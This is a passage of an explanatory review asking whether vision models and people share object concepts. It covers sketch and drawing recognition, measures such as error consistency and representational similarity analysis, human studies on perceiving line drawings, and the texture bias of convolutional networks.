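# Do vision models and humans share concepts? The evidence from sketches, caricatures and children's drawings

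## What would count as sharing a concept, and how is it measured?

People can usually recognize a rabbit in a photograph, a line drawing that traces its contours, a five-stroke sketch, a cartoon and a six-year-old's drawing. Computer vision models, the programs that sort photographs and answer questions about images, also recognize rabbits in photographs, and researchers have tested how well they recognize them in the other four kinds of picture. The tests bear on whether the models have learned something like the human concept of a rabbit or only regularities in their training images.

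The series is a useful test because the pixels change almost entirely from one picture to the next while the category stays the same. A photograph of a rabbit shows brown and gray fur, often against grass, while a line drawing of the same rabbit is mostly white paper. *From photos to sketches* (Singer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2022) measured this change using photographs of 42 objects, cut from their backgrounds. A professional artist drew each object twice, once as a line drawing that kept the contours but lost the color and texture, and once as a sketch that also dropped detail and distorted some contours and proportions. When the researchers compared raw pixels, similarities among the photographs poorly predicted similarities among the drawings, so a viewer relying on pixels would have to relearn the objects in each style.

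Pictures can also lose detail gradually. In their paper on *SEVA*, a benchmark of about 90,000 sketches, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) give the example of Pablo Picasso's *The Bull* (1945), a series of eleven lithographs that mostly grow sparser. Most people see a bull in every one, though perhaps also a moose or a buffalo. A picture can be interpreted in more ways as it loses lines, so a viewer with human-like concepts should become unsure about the same pictures as people do, and between the same alternatives.

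### Concepts and surface statistics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main philosophical views of what a concept is: a mental representation, an ability, or an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word. On the second view, the concept of a cat is the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Here, "concept" means a category representation that lets its holder recognize new instances, including ones that look different from those already seen.

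That definition is modest, and close to one that the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes among researchers who study animals. They often ask whether an animal's responses generalize at the level of a category. An animal or a neural network can pass such a test before we have settled whether it thinks. The entry itself uses the word more strictly, for elements of deliberate thought, and many theorists add that a thinker must be able to recombine these elements freely, so that anyone who can think that birds fly and that fish swim can also think that fish fly. A program that only sorts pictures has no concepts by that standard.

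How far must the recognition reach? The concept of a horse covers all horses whatever their breed, size and color, as the survey *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) puts the ordinary requirement. Drawings stretch it further, since a horse in ten pencil lines may have no discernible breed or color at all. (Strictly speaking it isn't a horse either. The viewer recognizes what the picture depicts, and the experiments score that as recognition of the category.)

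Surface statistics are image regularities, such as texture, color or background, that correlate with a category but do not determine membership in it. Photographs of rabbits often include grass, but a rabbit on a kitchen floor is still a rabbit. Even children separate appearance from membership in some cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites work by the psychologist Frank Keil in which children reliably judged that an animal born a skunk remains a skunk after it comes to look and behave like a cat.

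A model can nevertheless get many answers right by relying on surface statistics. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) repeats the stock example of a model that learns to recognize cows from pictures of pastures and may then fail on cows on a beach. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on superficial cues that predict the right answer in the training images but not elsewhere.

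Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, pointed out that a network can score well on new photographs either because it has captured the abstractions in the data or because the training and test photographs share the same superficial cues. Test photographs from the same source cannot separate the two explanations. So Jo and Bengio altered the images in ways that changed their statistics but left the objects recognizable to people. One version lost its fine detail (the high spatial frequencies), and another lost a random selection of frequencies. They trained networks on one version and tested them on all of them, using house numbers and small photographs of common objects, and found accuracy gaps of up to 28% between test sets. The networks are now outdated, but researchers still use the design. Line drawings extend it, because they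 change an image's statistics much more than a frequency filter does.

When Jo and Bengio trained networks on all the versions together, the gap closed, but they doubted that the networks had learned the concepts, because the networks might just have learned a wider range of statistics. The same doubt arises whenever a model that recognizes drawings has had drawings in its training set. Jo and Bengio also thought it unfair to compare their networks directly with a human, who has seen objects under far more varied lighting and from many more viewpoints.

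### Right answers, shared errors, shared organization

The claim that a model recognizes drawings as people do can mean that it gives the right answers, makes the same errors as people, or organizes objects internally as people do. Writers often conflate these claims, but none of them implies the next.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) stress in *Beyond accuracy* that a person and a model can be equally accurate while using very different strategies. For example, each may name 80 of 100 drawings correctly, but the person may fail on the very sparse drawings and the model on those with heavy shading. They add that the problem is worst when both score close to 100%, because hardly any errors are left to compare.

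Matching errors are better evidence, but they do not show how the answers were produced. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which return the same output for every input but reach it by different steps. They therefore treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy.

A network can also have a human-like internal organization and still give wrong answers. Singer and colleagues studied a network that misnamed most of their line drawings, yet the similarity structure of its internal responses to those drawings correlated with people's judgments of which objects were alike. The responses contained useful information that the final labeling step failed to use.

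### The models

Many of the comparisons use convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard version has 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million images. A CNN slides small filters across the picture. The early filters respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine those responses over increasingly large regions. VGG-16, a CNN from 2014 that psychologists still use, has five blocks of filters followed by three more layers, the last of which assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 categories. Training adjusts the network until the correct category tends to receive a high probability.

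A vision transformer (ViT) divides the picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. It can relate a rabbit's ears to its tail in an early layer, whereas a CNN's range grows gradually from layer to layer.

"CNN" and "ViT" describe how a model is built, while terms such as "self-supervised" describe how it is trained. Self-supervised models such as DINO learn without category labels. Roughly, they are trained to encode different crops and recolorings of the same photograph similarly. CLIP is trained on captioned images to encode each image similarly to its own caption and differently from other images' captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with candidate phrases ("a picture of a rabbit", "a picture of a cat") and picks the closest. A vision-language model (VLM) joins an image encoder to a language model, so a user can ask it in words what a drawing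 shows and get a written answer.

A model's design and its training can vary independently. The 17 models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested include vision transformers that share a basic design but learned from labeled ImageNet photographs, from ImageNet photographs without labels (DINO), or from captioned images from the web (CLIP). If these models differ on sketches, their basic design can't explain the difference. In CLIP's case, the cause would still be hard to identify, because CLIP was trained both with captions and on a different set of images.

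### Representations and the linear readout

At each layer, a model encodes an image $x$ as a list of numbers $z(x)$, called the image's representation or embedding. In the next-to-last layer of VGG-16, the list has 4,096 entries. The individual entries may not mean anything to a person, so researchers need a way to find out what information the list holds.

The usual tool is a linear readout. The researcher freezes the model and trains only a simple classifier on its representations. For category $k$, with weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, the classifier computes

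$$p(k \mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_k\cdot z(x)+b_k)}{\sum_m \exp(w_m\cdot z(x)+b_m)}.$$

For each category, the readout takes a weighted sum of the numbers, and it then turns the sums into probabilities. Mukherjee and colleagues trained such readouts on the final block of each of their models, using sketches. Their five-fold cross-validation meant fitting the readout on four fifths of the sketches, predicting the labels of the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every sketch's label had been predicted.

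A successful readout shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the model's representations, but not that the model would have given the answer by itself. The meaning of a success also depends on which images the readout was trained on. Success for a readout trained and tested on sketches means that the model's representations of sketched rabbits and sketched cats are separable. Training on photographs and testing on drawings is stricter, because the boundary between photographed rabbits and photographed cats must also separate the drawn ones. Singer and colleagues ran both kinds of test for the coarser distinction between manmade and natural objects.

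### Accuracy and the spread of answers

Accuracy is the share of images that a viewer names correctly, so it depends on what counts as an answer. In the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analyzed, people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, so random guessing would score about 6%. Singer and colleagues let people type any word. Models trained on ImageNet name particular breeds of dog, never just "dog". To score them, Geirhos and colleagues averaged a model's probabilities over all the breeds, while Singer and colleagues accepted any breed as correct, which they note may slightly inflate the network's score. Some test images have no single right answer, such as those that combine one object's shape with another's texture. For these images, researchers report the share of answers that match the shape.

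Accuracy also leaves out what happens when a picture is ambiguous. Suppose that twelve people label a sketch. If $p_k$ is the share of answers that go to label $k$, the Shannon entropy of the answers is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k .$$

Entropy measures how much a set of labels varies. If all twelve answers are "rabbit", the entropy is 0 bits. Nine "rabbit" and three "kangaroo" give 0.81 bits, an even split between the two gives 1, and an even split among four labels gives 2. Mukherjee and colleagues pooled the labels for 16 sketches of the same concept, all drawn under the same time limit, and computed the entropy for people and for each model. Comparing these entropies shows whether a model and people are similarly uncertain about a type of sketch, separately from how often each is right.

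Entropy depends only on how responses are divided among the labels, not on what the labels mean. An even split between "rabbit" and "kangaroo" has the same entropy as an even split between "rabbit" and "scissors". Mukherjee and colleagues therefore added a score for how close the wrong answers are in meaning to the right one. It runs from 0 to 1, is high when related labels appear more often than distant ones, and is close to 0.5 when all labels appear equally often.

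### Error consistency

Error consistency measures how far two viewers succeed and fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone predict. Geirhos and colleagues adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters.

Two viewers $i$ and $j$ see the same $n$ images. Let $e$ be the number of images on which both are right or both are wrong. Their observed agreement is $c_{obs}=e/n$. Some agreement would arise even if their errors had nothing to do with each other. If their accuracies are $p_i$ and $p_j$, the agreement to expect by chance is

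$$c_{exp}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j),$$

the probability that both are right plus the probability that both are wrong. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}.$$

Suppose each viewer is right on 80% of the images, and they agree in success or failure on 80%. Chance agreement is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, so

$$\kappa=\frac{0.80-0.68}{1-0.68}=\frac{0.12}{0.32}=0.375.$$

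With 100 images, these figures mean that both viewers succeed on 70, both fail on 10, and each fails alone on another 10. They therefore agree on 80% of the images. Independent viewers of the same accuracy would agree on 68% by chance and share about 4 failures.

Independent errors give a kappa of 0 on average, perfect overlap gives 1, and a negative value means the viewers tend to fail on different images. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) makes kappa more intuitive by relating it to the probability that one viewer copies the other's responses. In the simplest version, both viewers have the same accuracy, and one copies the other's success or failure on a fraction $q$ of the images and is independent on the rest. Kappa is then exactly $q$. The viewers in the example behave as if one copied the other on three images in eight.

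Kappa depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so two viewers who call a rabbit "kangaroo" and "scissors" count as agreeing. Its maximum is also lower when the viewers' accuracies differ. If a person names 95 of 100 drawings correctly and a model names 60, they can agree on at most 65, which caps kappa at about 0.15. Kappa is undefined when both viewers are always right, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend images on which performance is neither perfect nor at chance, and drawings often meet that condition for models.

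### Representational similarity analysis

Internal organization is harder to compare than answers, because the 4,096 numbers in a layer of VGG-16 have no counterparts in a person's judgments and don't line up with the numbers in another model. Neuroscientists had met the same problem with brain recordings, and *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced the method of that name (RSA) to relate recordings, behavior and computational models. The review *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* explains the idea with two cities, Madison in Wisconsin and São Paulo, which differ enormously in area but could still have similar layouts. Comparing their layouts means looking at the distances within each city, without having to match streets between them.

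RSA applies this to objects. For every pair of objects, the researcher computes how dissimilar the model's two representations are, often as 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the two lists of numbers. With $n$ objects there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the 42 objects of Singer and colleagues give 861. These dissimilarities form one table, and a second table holds the dissimilarities from people's judgments. The researcher then correlates the two tables. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the dissimilarities, because there is seldom reason to expect a straight-line relation between a model's dissimilarities and people's.

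This example uses invented values for a dog, a cat, a cup and a bowl. Rank 1 marks the most similar pair.

| Pair | Person | Rank | Model | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.20 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| dog–cup | 0.90 | 5 | 0.70 | 5 | 0 |
| dog–bowl | 0.80 | 3 | 0.60 | 4 | 1 |
| cat–cup | 0.95 | 6 | 0.50 | 3 | 9 |
| cat–bowl | 0.85 | 4 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| cup–bowl | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |

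The squared differences add up to 16. With six pairs and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times16}{6\,(6^2-1)}=1-\frac{96}{210}\approx0.54.$$

The person and the model both place the two animals close together and the two vessels close together. They differ on which animal is furthest from which vessel, especially for the cat and the cup. An RSA score can depend heavily on the choice of coefficient, as it does here, so it means little unless the coefficient is named. The Pearson correlation of the same values is 0.78. Kendall's tau-a, which Nili and colleagues recommend when some of the models being compared predict ties, is 0.33, because the person and the model give the same order in 10 of the 15 possible comparisons between pairs and the opposite order in 5.

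The same procedure can compare a single model's responses to two styles of image. Singer and colleagues built one table from a network's responses to photographs and another from its responses to drawings of the same objects. A high correlation between the tables means that the network arranges the objects similarly in both styles. It does not show that people arrange them the same way.

### The odd-one-out task

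The human table has to come from somewhere. One could ask people to rate the similarity of a dog and a cup from 1 to 10, but such ratings depend on what else a person has in mind. In the odd-one-out task people see three objects and choose the one that least belongs. Setting aside one object in effect pairs the other two, so the similarity of $x$ and $y$ is

$$s(x,y)=\frac{\text{trials with } x, y \text{ and some } z \text{ in which people reject } z}{\text{all trials with } x, y \text{ and some } z}.$$

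The third object varies from trial to trial, so the score averages over many contexts. For example, a cup and a bowl belong together when the third object is a dog, but perhaps less obviously when it is a saucer.

The largest collection of such choices covers photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, gathered 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people. Judging every possible triplet once would have taken 1.06 billion choices. To fill the gaps, the researchers described each object by 66 numbers, fitted to predict people's choices. Many of these numbers have a plain interpretation, such as how colorful an object is or whether it has to do with animals.

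The same test works for models. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, computed the similarity of each pair in a triplet as the dot product $z_i\cdot z_j$, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. The image left out of the most similar pair was the odd one out. This rule gives one definite choice for each triplet. People are less definite, so a rule that gives probabilities suits them better. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, used such a rule, in which the chance of rejecting image $k$ is proportional to $\exp(s_{ij})$, where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of the other two images. This similarity also depends on a fourth image that serves as context. For example, when the context is a deer, a dog and a horse-drawn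 cart belong together and a canoe is the odd one out.

An experimenter can put the question to a VLM in words. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did this with language models and the names of objects in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, using a variant in which one item is the reference and the model picks which of two others is more like it. They argue that giving people and models essentially the same test is fairer than comparing human choices with a model's internal numbers, especially as there is no general rule for which layer to read.

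Odd-one-out agreement and RSA can score the same data quite differently. The four objects in the table above form four triplets, each containing either both animals or both vessels. That pair is always the closest for both the person and the model, so they reject the same object every time. Their choices agree 100%, but the rank correlation is 0.54, because the choices depend only on which pair is closest, while the correlation also depends on the order of the distant pairs.

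### The noise ceiling

People disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can match them. If 60% of people pick the cup as the odd one out in a triplet, 30% the bowl and 10% the spoon, a model that gives one answer can match at most 60% of them. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this disagreement, and a model's score should be compared with it.

For the choices that Hebart and colleagues collected, the ceiling is about 68%, and guessing would yield 33%. Their 66-number map correctly predicted 64% of choices that weren't used to build it, which is close to the ceiling. When the same person saw the same triplet twice, the two choices matched about 86% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because only 16 to 20 other triplets came in between and people may have remembered their answer. Still, the gap between 68% and 86% suggests that a good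 part of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people, which a single map for everyone cannot capture.

In RSA the ceiling has to be estimated, and Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for it. For the upper bound, they correlate each person's table with the average of all the tables. With rank correlations, they rank the entries first. The average includes the person's own data, so the result is a little too high. For the lower bound, they leave that person out of the average, which makes the result a little too low. The formula for error consistency has no such ceiling, and the natural benchmark is the kappa between two people.

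Nili and colleagues also say that if the best model falls short of the ceiling, there is room for a better model. If it reaches a ceiling far below 1, they say the data are too noisy to reveal any faults the model still has, and the experiment needs improving.

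## Why can people recognize an object from a few lines?

People can recognize a rabbit from a few lines, even though real objects have no lines around them. A real rabbit differs from the grass behind it in color, brightness and texture. Researchers disagree about why lines are enough. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1968 that pictures are symbols that people must learn to read, like written words. Many vision scientists think instead that a line excites the same brain cells as the edge of a real object. Aaron Hertzmann, a computer graphics researcher at Adobe, proposes that people see a line drawing as a realistic image of a white scene under unusual light.

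### Convention, edges and realism

If drawing is a convention, a viewer who has never learned it should see only marks on paper, as a person who cannot read Japanese sees only shapes. Children should need to be taught to recognize objects in drawings, and animals should be unable to recognize them.

Sayim and Cavanagh (2011) explain the edge account in *What Line Drawings Reveal About the Visual Brain*. Many cells in the visual cortex respond to contours of a particular orientation but not to uniform areas. They evolved to find the edges of objects, where one side is usually lighter than the other, but they also respond to a thin line, which has the same brightness on both sides. The lines of a drawn cube therefore excite roughly the same cells as the edges of a real cube. If this account is right, people don't need to learn to recognize line drawings, and from early on, the brain should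 respond similarly to a drawing and a photograph.

A drawing of every edge in a scene, including the edges of shadows, is usually unreadable. When Sayim and Cavanagh reduced a strongly shadowed face to its contours, it became a meaningless tangle. Artists leave shadow borders out. Sayim and Cavanagh conclude that the visual system must also discard them at some stage, but they acknowledge that nobody knows where or how.

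*The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception* (Hertzmann, 2021) adds that people easily tell a thin black line from the border of a dark silhouette, though both excite edge detectors. People also recognize objects in mosaics, stippling and Impressionist paintings, whose edges look nothing like those in a natural scene. The edge account would need a separate explanation for each style.

His own explanation, which Hertzmann (2020), in *Why Do Line Drawings Work?*, calls the realism hypothesis, starts from a recipe in computer graphics. Paint everything in a scene matte white. Remove all the lights except one at the viewer's eye, like a miner's headlamp. If $\mathbf{p}$ is a point on a surface, $\mathbf{n}$ the direction the surface faces there (as a vector of length 1) and $\mathbf{c}$ the position of the eye, the brightness of the point is

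$$I=\frac{\mathbf{n}\cdot(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{p})}{\lVert\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{p}\rVert}.$$

When a matte white object is lit from the viewer's position, the brightness at each point is the cosine of the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the viewer. It is 1 where the surface faces the viewer and 0 where it turns out of sight. On a distant ball, brightness is still 0.87 halfway from the center to the rim and 0.44 at nine tenths of the way, then drops quickly to 0, so the ball looks white with a dark outline.

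Tracing the points where $I=0$ gives the outlines of smooth objects. Tracing the darkest paths through regions that are dim but not black adds folds and hollows. Cast shadows don't appear because the light comes from the eye, and texture doesn't appear because the white paint hides it. The recipe thus explains why artists leave out the edges of shadows and textures, which Sayim and Cavanagh's account has trouble explaining.

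Hertzmann doesn't assume that anyone has seen such a scene. People have seen white things, such as bones and mushrooms, and things lit by a single source, such as a full moon behind the viewer. They are also good at making sense of new combinations of familiar shapes, materials and lighting.

Straight edges fit the hypothesis less well. A white cube lit by a headlamp has plain gray faces with no dark lines between them, yet artists draw those lines and viewers understand them. Hertzmann suggests that viewers may interpret the lines as rounded corners, painted markings or thin grooves, or may have learned what they mean. Because so many explanations are possible, the cube provides little evidence against the hypothesis and none for it.

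Some evidence also supports the edge account. When Forrester Cole and colleagues asked artists to draw three-dimensional computer models, methods based on image edges and brightness gradients best predicted where the artists put their lines. Hertzmann replies that predicting where people draw lines doesn't explain why viewers see shape in them. An artist may add a line to a nose, for example, because the nose would otherwise look flat. He also accepts that a drawing might excite the same edge cells as the headlamp image, in which case both accounts would be true. These two accounts conflict more with Goodman's than with each other, because only Goodman's makes recognition depend on learning a code.

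### Viewers with little experience of pictures

The obvious test is to show drawings to someone who has never learned about them. Hochberg and Brooks (1962) did this with one boy in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*. His parents taught him words using only toys and other solid objects, kept pictures away from him as far as they could and never named one in his hearing. By 19 months he was looking for pictures himself. He glimpsed a horse on a television in the next room and cried "dog", and he pointed to a decal on his high chair and said "baby". The researchers decided to test him before his parents had to start responding when he named pictures.

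They handed him 21 cards with pictures of familiar things, such as a car, a shoe, a doll and keys. With one exception, he saw the line drawings of an object before any photograph of it, so he couldn't learn from the photograph. Two judges who had not attended the session then listened to recordings and tried to identify the objects from the boy's words alone, choosing from eight names. If we count only the drawings that both judges identified correctly, the probability of doing so well by chance was under 0.01.

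The boy had seen some pictures. He often passed a Japanese print at home and billboards on the road, and six times he came across a picture book or a label on a jar of baby food. His toys may also have given him some related practice, since a doll or a toy car is a simplified likeness too. The experiment therefore shows that he did not need instruction, but it does not rule out that he needed exposure. Although he was only one child, his result is enough to refute the claim that every child must be taught.

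Other evidence comes from cultures with few pictures. John Kennedy and A. S. Ross reported in 1975 that the Songe of Papua New Guinea could recognize objects in outline drawings. Hertzmann cites their study as evidence that people can recognize objects this way without ever having seen a picture.

Experiments in southern Africa seemed to contradict this. *A Psychology of Picture Perception* (Kennedy, 1974) reviews a 1960 study in which William Hudson showed drawings to black and white South Africans with varying amounts of schooling. All the groups identified the people and animals fairly consistently, and nobody called the elephant a man. The groups differed on the lines Hudson meant to convey depth. Many white participants saw two converging lines as a road, while many black participants saw them as spears or a hole.

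Kennedy finds both readings reasonable, because the lines were sketchy. He also doubts that people performed their best in the sessions. A white experimenter was asking Black laborers odd questions in apartheid South Africa, and some took as long as an hour to answer.

Deregowski (1972), in *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, concluded from experiments in Africa that perceiving pictures requires some form of learning, though he accepted that a 19-month-old can recognize objects in them. Both can be true if people can recognize a drawn elephant without being taught but have to learn how a few lines indicate its distance.

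People in different cultures seem to draw things more alike than they would if line drawings were an arbitrary code. In *The Edge Statistics of Drawings from Around the World*, Endejan and Smith (2026) asked 30 adults in six places, from Bora communities in the Amazon to cities in Japan, to draw 50 common things. In all six places, drawings of living things had a smaller share of long line segments and less symmetry than drawings of nonliving things. Drawings of man-made things had more horizontal and vertical lines than drawings of natural ones. The study looked at how people draw, so it is only indirect evidence of how they recognize drawings.

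Animals are a harder case for Goodman because they have no drawing conventions. Sayim and Cavanagh cite experiments in which chimpanzees recognized line drawings. In *Probing the Neural Basis of Visual Abstraction* (2025), Qudrat, Taghian Alamooti and colleagues tested two macaques on 1,000 sketches of ten kinds of object. The sketches came from *Quick, Draw!*, an online game in which people sketch against the clock. Each sketch appeared for a tenth of a second, and the monkey then chose which of two object images the sketch represented. Both monkeys were right more than 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

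The researchers also recorded from 384 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing important for recognizing objects. A linear readout of this activity identified the object with about 83% accuracy, again against chance of 50%. AlexNet, a 2012 CNN, predicted which sketches the monkeys would find easy or hard with a correlation of 0.42. This is about the noise ceiling, which was only about 0.4, so the data were too noisy to detect finer differences between the monkeys and the network. Monkeys also need training to do a task like this, so the result does not show what they see in the first sketch they are shown.

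### How quickly, and from which lines

Adults who have grown up with drawings recognize them very quickly. Biederman (1987) describes experiments that he and Ginny Ju later published in full. People saw common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds, either in color photographs or in simple line drawings of their main parts. In three experiments they named the object, and in a fourth they said whether it matched a given name. On average, people responded 11 milliseconds faster to the photographs, but their error rate was 3.9% higher. Color didn't help even for objects with a characteristic color, such as bananas.

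The result may not extend to every kind of object. Wurm, Legge and colleagues point out in *Color Improves Object Recognition in Normal and Low Vision* (1993) that 25 of the 29 objects were man-made things with well-defined shapes, such as cameras and hairdryers. The drawings may also have had an advantage, since edges are harder to find in a photograph. Wurm and colleagues tested food, partly because natural things tend to have less regular shapes than tools. People named the food faster in color images than in gray images of the same brightness.

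In *Effect of surface characteristics and style of production*, people took longer to name drawings with narrow lines, so the difference in naming time between drawings and photographs depends partly on line width.

How quickly adults recognize line drawings is weak evidence for or against Goodman's view, because adults also read printed words in a fraction of a second, a skill they had to learn. Which lines people need to recognize an object is more informative.

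Biederman proposed that people recognize an object by finding a few simple volumes in it, such as cylinders, cones and bricks, and noting how they fit together. In one experiment, 48 people saw drawings of objects for a tenth of a second each, and some drawings left out most of the object's parts. An airplane that needed nine parts to look complete might be drawn with only its fuselage and wings. People named such complex objects with almost 90% accuracy from three or four parts.

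In another experiment, Biederman's group erased pieces of the lines themselves. When the gaps fell in the middle of a line or smooth curve, people could mentally fill them in, and they named most of the objects if they had enough time. In the other versions, the gaps were placed where parts met, so that the remaining lines seemed to continue into the wrong part. The handle of a cup, for example, ran smoothly into the back of its rim. The median error rate for these drawings was 100%, and for most of them even five seconds of viewing did not help.

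Biederman acknowledged that these experiments did not test his list of 36 volumes, but they do show that recognition depends on whether the lines let a viewer work out the parts of a solid object. We would have no reason to expect this if line drawings were an arbitrary code. The finding is consistent with both the edge account and the realism hypothesis.

### Brain responses to photographs and drawings

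If the brain had to do extra decoding to recognize drawings, its response to a drawn rabbit should resemble its response to a photographed one only after a delay. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition for Natural Images* (Singer, Cichy and Hebart, 2023) tested for such a delay using 48 objects, each shown as a color photograph, a detailed line drawing and a sparser, distorted sketch. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, measured the timing of responses in 22 people. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, located the responses in 23 people, most of whom were also in the MEG group.

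The researchers trained a classifier to tell two objects apart from the brain activity they evoked, and repeated this for every pair of objects. In the MEG data, accuracy peaked about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, for photographs, drawings and sketches alike. When the researchers trained the classifier on one type of picture and tested it on another, accuracy was still above chance and again peaked at about 100 milliseconds. In the fMRI data, this transfer worked in both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds more to objects than to scrambled images.

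The match was incomplete, as accuracy was lower across picture types than within one type. The researchers describe this as tolerance to the style of depiction rather than invariance. The MEG signal also distinguished photographed objects better than drawn ones, and drawn objects better than sketched ones.

These results are evidence against a slow decoding step, at least in adults who, like these participants, have already seen all the pictures. They are weaker evidence that the brain has recognized a rabbit by 100 milliseconds. Each category had only one example, such as a single rabbit, and the artist drew it from its photograph, so the drawing and photograph shared much of their outline. A classifier could transfer from one to the other using the outline alone, as the edge account would predict.

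Broader categories reduce this problem. In *Dissociable representations of object category and stimulus format*, Yao and Grill-Spector (2026) showed nine adults photographs, line drawings and emojis of faces, words, hands, places and objects that people handle. Activity in the outer part of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, grouped the pictures mainly by what they showed, while activity in the inner part grouped them mainly by format. The brain evidently keeps track of how a thing is depicted as well as what it is, so people can recognize a drawn hand without mistaking it for a real one.

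### What people still have to learn

People often fail to recognize sketches. They correctly classified 73% of those in the TU-Berlin collection, which has 20,000 sketches in 250 categories, according to *A Lightweight Convolutional Neural Network for Real-Time Recognition of Hand-Drawn Geometric Shapes* (2026). Random guessing would get 0.4% right.

Sayim and Cavanagh think viewers rely heavily on memory when a drawing is very sparse. If a few lines match a familiar object, the viewer fills in the rest. To see a rabbit in two long ears and a curve, the viewer has to know what rabbits look like, which is different from knowing how people draw them. Someone who knew every drawing convention but had never seen a rabbit could fail to recognize the drawing.

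Other marks depend on convention. Artists use lines to suggest motion and smells, although a smell has no visible edge for a line to copy. Hertzmann accepts that viewers must learn to read marks that have no physical interpretation. He suspects that they may also have to learn to read highly stylized pictures, including children's drawings.

He even allows that all perception of line drawings might be learned, but very quickly, because it has so much in common with ordinary vision. This makes his hypothesis harder to test, since it would also be consistent with a viewer failing to recognize the first drawing but recognizing the tenth.

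### What the dispute means for models

Hertzmann intends the realism hypothesis to cover any system that understands real images, "whether the system is biological or engineered by humans". A model that understands photographs should therefore also understand line drawings, even without training on them.

He tried this informally with a program trained only on photographs and live-action video to estimate how far away each part of a scene is. It gave plausible depths for some line drawings, especially of streets, and its best results were about as good as its usual results on photographs. It did badly on other drawings. Hertzmann's 2021 paper calls this a successful test, but that overstates what a few selected examples with mixed results can show.

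Suppose a model correctly names rabbits in photographs but not in drawings. If drawings are a convention that people must learn, the model may only lack experience, like a person looking at an unfamiliar script. If ordinary vision is enough to read drawings, the failure shows that the model does not process photographs as people do. It may be relying on fur and grass, for example.

The human evidence favors the second interpretation for drawings that follow an object's contours. A boy with no instruction could name the objects in such drawings, and adults' brains respond to the drawings much as they do to photographs. We learn less from a model's failure on a five-stroke sketch, or on a pair of converging lines that stands for a road, because people also need knowledge or practice to read these and often disagree about them.

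Even with contour drawings, a model may fail because it has learned too little about solid objects rather than too little about drawings. Hochberg and Brooks thought the boy responded to lines as he had already learned to respond to the edges of surfaces, and he had learned about those by playing with solid toys. Training on photographs doesn't show a model a toy from all sides or how its outline changes as it turns. If that is why the model fails, more varied experience of objects might help it as much as training on drawings.

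## Do models go by texture where people go by shape?

A model that recognizes rabbits by their fur will fail on line drawings, even if it does well on photographs. In 2018 two research groups reported that the CNNs of the time relied much less on overall shape than people do. Networks with ordinary training still rely mostly on texture, but models trained on more images, or on altered ones, use shape more. A few now score as high as people on the standard test.

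Children rely on shape when they learn words. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed children an unfamiliar object, called it a "dax" or some other nonsense word, and asked which of several other objects was also a dax. According to a figure in a Macmillan textbook, the children most often chose the object of the same shape, even if its size or surface texture was different. Psychologists call this preference the shape bias, and many laboratories have since found it in young children tested with solid objects. Three-year-olds sometimes carry it too far and apply the name of a deformable thing to other things of the same shape.

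The children were deciding which other objects a new name applies to. Researchers who compare people with models use the same term slightly differently, for whether a viewer goes by shape or texture when recognizing a familiar category.

### Images with conflicting cues

Ordinary photographs can't show whether a model relies on shape or texture, because things shaped like cats nearly always have cat fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first removed the texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and edge drawings. Four CNNs recognized far fewer of these than people did. But the networks had never seen such images in training, which might fully explain the gap. The researchers therefore made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another.

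The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and airplane. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an elephant, the texture was a patch of skin. Bottles have no characteristic surface, so their texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks named correctly. Otherwise, a network might have ignored the elephant skin only because it couldn't recognize it.

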